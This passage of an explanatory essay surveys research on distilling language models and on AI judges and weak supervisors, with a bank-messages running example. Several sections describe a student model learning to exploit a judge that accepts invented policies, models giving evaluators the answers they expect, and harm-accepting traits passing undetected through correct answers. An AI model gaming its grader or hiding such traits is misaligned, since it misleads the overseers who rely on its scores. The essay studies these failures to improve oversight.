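The test should also count unreadable outputs as failures. Developers save several versions of a student during training and keep the one that scores best. In 13 sets of saved versions that each included both healthy and failing students, choosing by the quality of the readable lists alone picked a failing version eight times, while random choice would be expected to pick one about four times. Scoring unreadable lists as zero never picked a failing version. Thirteen sets are too few to show that ignoring unreadable lists is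 worse than choosing at random.

### Teachers misled by the student's mistakes

Suppose the bank's student is answering the earlier loan question and writes that 1,100 × 1.1 = 1,220. Two lines later it writes "1,220 / 10 =". A teacher that would have solved the problem correctly from the start gives 122 a high probability because it follows from the text so far, so the student's wrong answer gets a good score.

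Thinking Machines Lab reports an example in which a student was asked how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but did not penalise the wrong final answer. This is reasonable if the low scores come early enough to correct the student. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes the wider risk that text sampled from the student can make the teacher's feedback less useful.

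*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how often the teacher goes wrong when it continues a student's answer. The researchers took a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's answers to mathematics problems, cut each one at eight points, and had a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish it 16 times from each cut. They first looked at 85 wrong answers to problems that the teacher usually solved on its own. The teacher got 82% right when it started from nothing, but 29% when it continued from the last cut, about seven eighths of the way through the student's answer. From that last cut, 35% of its continuations ended in exactly the student's wrong answer, compared with 1% when it started from nothing.

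The teacher still reached the right answer at least 93% of the time when it continued from the student's correct answers, so length alone does not explain the fall. Some problems were also too hard for the teacher from the start. Counting both causes, the teacher scored about a third of all training tokens at points from which it would reach the right answer less than 20% of the time.

The teacher could still recognise mistakes in the student's unfinished text. When it was asked to list them without being given the correct answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, as judged by another AI model. This share was no lower where the teacher's continuations were usually wrong. It does not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

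Critique-guided distillation uses this ability. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher lists the errors using an answer key. The student keeps its text up to the last listed error and rewrites the rest with access to the critique. The teacher also has access to the critique when it scores the new text, but the student trains on that text without the critique. From three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher could reach the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 14% from the same point in the original.

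The student averaged 54.7% over six mathematics benchmarks, up from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. A much simpler change, limiting the student's answers to 8,192 tokens during training, achieved more than half of that gain, with an average of 52.6%. The limit cuts off the later text, where scores are less reliable. Showing the student the correct answer without a critique gave only 48.7%, perhaps because the student learned to state answers without deriving them. Students whose teachers saw the answer in advance had a similar problem.

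Training on the student's own text can also sometimes keep the teacher's habits from passing to the student. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained English-speaking students with each combination of KL direction and text source. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own text. The researchers suggest that the teacher, despite its instructions, still gave high probabilities to English words after English text. If a teacher's predictions follow whatever the student has written, it may fail to pass on some of its own habits for the same reason that it fails to correct the student's mistakes.

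### Students that tolerate noisy scores

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) offers an explanation for why on-policy distillation works as well as it does when so many scores are unreliable. It examines the scores that teachers gave to the tokens of the student's final answer, and defines a score as noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. The share of noisy scores was 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of wrong ones, so the sign of its score was almost useless for telling them apart.

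The researchers then trained one student only on the answers with noisy scores, one only on the other answers, and one on all of them. All three did about equally well.

This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems. The definition covers only the final answer, and the teacher may have scored the many other tokens in each solution correctly. The student is also often nearly certain of its answer by the time it writes it, and Ding and Zhang found that tokens the student is nearly certain of have almost no effect on training.

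In their other experiments, training on only the 20% of tokens that the student had found least probable worked as well as training on all of them. The researchers then removed the teacher and gave each of these tokens a fixed score of −0.5, and the student improved about as much as it had with a teacher. With a fixed score of +0.2, its outputs became nonsense. They conclude that on-policy distillation may work mainly by making the student less likely to generate improbable tokens, which requires no knowledge from the teacher. A refined version without a teacher, which gives stronger negative scores where the student is more uncertain, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 13% to 49% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 32% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

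The formula behind *ErrOPD* fits part of this explanation, because reverse KL removes choices much faster than it adds them. If the student makes a choice 5% of the time and the teacher makes it 0.1% of the time, the push against that choice is 0.38. If the probabilities are swapped, the push towards it is only 0.008. Under forward KL, both pushes would be 0.1.

But suppressing improbable tokens can't explain everything students learn. One student in *ErrOPD* closed the list early in 1.3% of its samples before distillation and in about 21% after 42 steps of reverse KL, close to its teacher's 19%. A fixed negative score would have made that error rarer. The teacher's scores may therefore have little effect on a student's average in mathematics but still determine which specific errors it makes. Ding and Zhang compared their students mainly by benchmark scores, which would not reveal such a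 difference.

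## What do label errors mean for AI systems that supervise other AI systems?

When one AI model supervises another, the harm from the supervisor's errors depends on how the student learns from it. A student that copies a judge's verdicts will repeat a rare error only rarely, but one that trains to win the judge's approval can learn to produce the same error often. A low error rate also doesn't guarantee safety, because students can pick up a teacher's behaviour from answers that are all correct.

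### Imitating a judge and being rewarded by one

Developers who lack an answer key for reinforcement learning can use an AI judge instead. The judge accepts or rejects each finished answer, and training makes the accepted ones more likely.

Random errors in a judge's verdicts do limited damage. If the judge gives a wrong verdict with probability e on every answer, right answers get an average score of 1 − e and wrong ones get e. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, which slows training, but right answers still score higher on average as long as e is below one half. The same holds for preference labels, where the judge picks the better of two replies. If a judge would pick the better reply 90% of the time and a fifth of its choices are then reversed at random, the better reply is still chosen 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

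A systematic error gives the student something to exploit. Suppose the bank's student writes replies to customers. At first 60% are right, 39% are wrong, and another 1% are wrong but cite a bank policy that does not exist. In each round the judge accepts some replies, and the student trains on those until it writes each kind of reply as often as it appears among them. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the share of each kind changes by the rule

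new share = old share × acceptance rate / share of all replies accepted

Judge A gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of replies. Judge B rejects all ordinary wrong replies and a random 10% of right ones, but it always accepts replies that contain an invented policy. On the first batch, Judge B wrongly rejects 6% of replies and wrongly accepts 1%, so it is wrong about only 7%.

| Rounds of training | Right replies with Judge A | Right replies with Judge B | Replies that Judge B accepts |
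|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 91% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 47% | 95% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 10% | 99% |

Judge B is the better judge for one round but a very poor one after 60. Its acceptance rate keeps rising while the replies get worse, so the bank could not tell from its scores when to stop. By contrast, a model that learned to imitate Judge B's most common verdict on each kind of reply in the first batch would judge 99% of those replies correctly.

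The example understates the problem in real training because its student starts with only one trick and never finds another. It also overstates the problem in one respect, since developers often penalise a student for moving far from where it started. A similar problem may already affect leading models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and does not establish how the model came to behave this way.

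### When the supervisor is weaker than the student

So far the supervisor has usually been the stronger model. People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a stand-in for that problem at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger student on the result. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure was

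performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as if its labels had been correct scores 100%. In an image test, for example, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network, with an accuracy of 56.6%. Its student reached 64.2% and would have reached 74.9% with correct labels, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%.

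The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
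| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies |

Student models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. According to the researchers, a large model already has much of the knowledge a task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. The same explanation may apply to the student models that improved at mathematics after training on wrong solutions.

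The weakest result came on reward modelling, the task closest to real practice. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make a chatbot score highly on it. Burns and colleagues did only the first step. They list as an open problem whether a reward model that had learned well from a weak supervisor would remain reliable when a chatbot is trained to maximise its score. Judge B fails under that kind of training.

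### Learning the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found that student models began to copy their supervisors' errors surprisingly early in training. On the preference task, each student went through the data once, so it never saw the same comparison twice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the human labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of that single pass. The student was therefore learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

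Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real project with a weak supervisor may not have. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor left it 10 points short of its best result.

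The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. They often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two must share errors on at least 10% of the inputs. Yet larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that reproducing a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model, at least from limited data.

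Their confidence loss makes such disagreement easier. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The training target is a weighted average of the supervisor's probability and the student's own answer, which counts as 1 or 0. The weight on the student's answer, α, rises during the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a message an 80% probability of reporting fraud and the student answers that it does not. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.2, so training pushes the student towards "no fraud".

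With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Small students did slightly worse with it. The method reinforces the student's existing predictions, so they need to be more accurate than the supervisor's labels. It also depends on the share of positive answers. The researchers set the student's cut-off so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced data. The bank would need a different cut-off because fraud messages make up only 5% of its total.

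### Equal error rates, different students

Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether the kind of error matters when the error rate stays the same. They trained simple classifiers, as supervisors and students, on a language model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them and so could copy any supervisor perfectly. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random to match each supervisor's error rate exactly. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

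A third version of the experiment added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student learned the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the flips. Theory predicts this for a teacher that makes both kinds of error.

The same pattern appeared in full language models. The researchers flipped correct labels to match the weak supervisor's error rate, choosing random examples, the longest ones, the shortest ones, or those on which the strong model was most or least sure of the right answer. The results varied widely. When the errors were random, students kept improving throughout training. When the errors followed an easy pattern, such as "wrong on long questions", students quickly learned it.

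In the most extreme case, every question included a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought, so copying the supervisor took no skill. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

That last test explains the researchers' main warning about their results. Their students had never been trained to predict a small language model's outputs. Future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human evaluator would say, including the evaluator's mistakes. Such a model could learn to give the answer its evaluator expects, even where it could give a better one. The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the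 tests, answered correctly by people. The image experiment partly addresses this second concern, since its students' pretraining included no classification labels and they still beat AlexNet.

Human supervisors are also likely to be reliable on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. One way to avoid their errors is to train only on easy cases. When Burns and colleagues did this with correct labels for chess, the students improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but did no better than before, or slightly worse, on the hardest ones. Results were better on the language questions, where large models often performed well overall after training on easy examples.

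Later theory explains why copying is hard to avoid. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the distance D between two models' predictions by KL divergence and prove that

D(truth, student) ≥ D(truth, supervisor) − C × √D(supervisor, student)

where C is a positive constant. The student can get closer to the truth than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, yet ordinary training works to remove disagreement. The same bound holds in the other direction, with a plus sign, so disagreement can also make the student worse. For a class of problems with numerical outputs, and under further assumptions, they prove that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement.

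Experiments tested the theory on preference labels for harmless replies, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. A given student did better with a more capable supervisor. The analysis also covers calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor becomes badly calibrated too. If that student later labels data, this would undermine any filter that relies on its confidence.

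### Judging work that has no answer key

Researchers could measure the supervisor's mistakes in these experiments because every question had a recorded answer. Some of the work that developers most want AI to supervise, such as AI safety research, has no recorded answers. AI models already take part in that research, though someone still has to decide which projects are worth doing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study in which models work on weak-to-strong supervision itself.

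*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The test kept only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

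This care was necessary because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of the other pair of researchers an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, counting only strong-confidence judgements, agreement was 68%. Applying the two-point rule raised it to 77%, which served as the human score. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs.

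The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so its true rate of agreement could be little better than chance, and is probably lower than the human score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance.

On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. If that is right, the error is partly systematic, and a student model rewarded by such a judge would learn to write proposals that follow the question closely, whether or not the research was worth doing.

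The test is a limited measure of judgement. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But METR, which evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

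Models do much better when they get feedback from experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design experiments, see the results and try again. On eight such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. So models can be skilled at research despite their poor results on proposals, but a developer cannot yet assume that a model with that skill can also judge research without seeing results.

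### Correct answers that still carry the teacher's behaviour

A teacher model can be unsafe to learn from even when an answer key exists and its labels contain no errors. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal and one that tended to avoid such risks. Both remained about as good as the original model at reasoning questions.

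The two teachers and the original model then answered thousands of science and technical questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models had answered correctly at least once and, for each one, saved one correct answer from each teacher. They checked the answers against an answer key or, for one of the two collections, with another AI model. The students therefore trained on the same questions, with answers that had all passed the check.

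Afterwards the researchers gave the students ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between its task and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. These are the shares of cases in which each model avoided the harm:

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
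| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students picked up most of the difference between their teachers from answers to ordinary questions. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and in one pairing it almost disappeared. Tang and Yen gave their teachers these attitudes on purpose, so the experiment did not measure how strongly a teacher's natural tendencies would pass to its students.

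A developer might not notice the change. On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students of different teachers showed no consistent difference. The answers did not look suspicious either. Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When the researchers left these tokens out of training, the effect fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite student. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not cause this drop.

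A developer could use that method only with a second teacher for comparison. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference, and sometimes added new shifts that depended on the rewriting model. Further training on preferences made all the tested students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than the student of the original model.

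Tang and Yen also found that the behaviour could pass through scores alone. They used on-policy distillation with reverse KL, which had mostly blocked a rare error in short runs in *ErrOPD*, but the students of the two teachers still differed by 7.4 and 9.1 points on ManagerBench. None of these cases involves wrong answers that a filter could remove.

### When students become teachers

A developer can use a student to label data for the next student, and so on. Suppose each student loses a share L of its teacher's correct answers and fixes a share F of the wrong ones. Accuracy then drifts towards

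F / (F + L)

whatever the first teacher's accuracy was. If L is 3% and F is 10%, a line of models that starts at 90% drifts down to 77%. If the students never fix an error, accuracy reaches 66% after ten generations and keeps falling.

Suppose someone checks the labels before each new student trains and corrects a fifth of the wrong ones. Accuracy then settles near 87%, even if the students themselves fix none of the errors. This assumes the check can find any error. Errors that it always misses build up as if there were no check.

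Generated text can lose rare material even when it contains no outright errors. If one customer message in 1,000 concerns a lost inheritance document, a sample of 1,000 generated messages has about a 37% chance of containing none. A student trained from scratch on a sample with none would not learn to write such messages, and neither would any model trained on the student's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports this loss in several types of model trained indiscriminately on generated data, and calls it irreversible. Fresh messages from real customers would restore the missing kind, which is one reason the researchers expect data from real human use to become more valuable.

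### Can another model check the labels?

There is still a good case for using AI labels. They cost far less than human labels and, in Pangakis and Wolken's tests, produced students that were about as good. Human labels are imperfect too, since the safety researchers had 53% agreement before discussion. With enough data, the effect of random errors mostly disappears, and a capable student may not copy every systematic error. For a task like sorting bank messages, where an expert can check a sample and mistakes do little harm, paying people to label everything would often be a waste.

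The case against concerns errors that the models share. Suppose the bank's teacher labels 10,000 messages as fraud or not and gets 1,000 wrong. The bank asks a second model, also 90% accurate, to label them again, and keeps only the labels on which the two agree:

| | Errors independent | 700 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on which the models agree | 8,200 | 9,400 |
| Wrong labels among them | 100 | 700 |
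| Error rate of the labels kept | 1.2% | 7.4% |

The second model is much less useful when it shares the teacher's errors, but the higher agreement makes the labels look better. It also leaves an expert with only 600 disagreements to settle instead of 1,800, so the process looks more efficient. Real models can share errors to this extent or more. For example, all seven language models in Yue's study labeled comments containing "you" as toxic too often. If the student is then trained to get approval from a judge model that makes the same error, the training will not penalize it.

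Adding a third similar model would not help much. An expert who checked 100 of the agreed labels, chosen at random, would expect to find about one error in the first case and seven in the second. The bank can easily do this check. It is much harder to do for research proposals, where experts need to discuss a single pair before they agree, and where developers would most like a model to do the judging.
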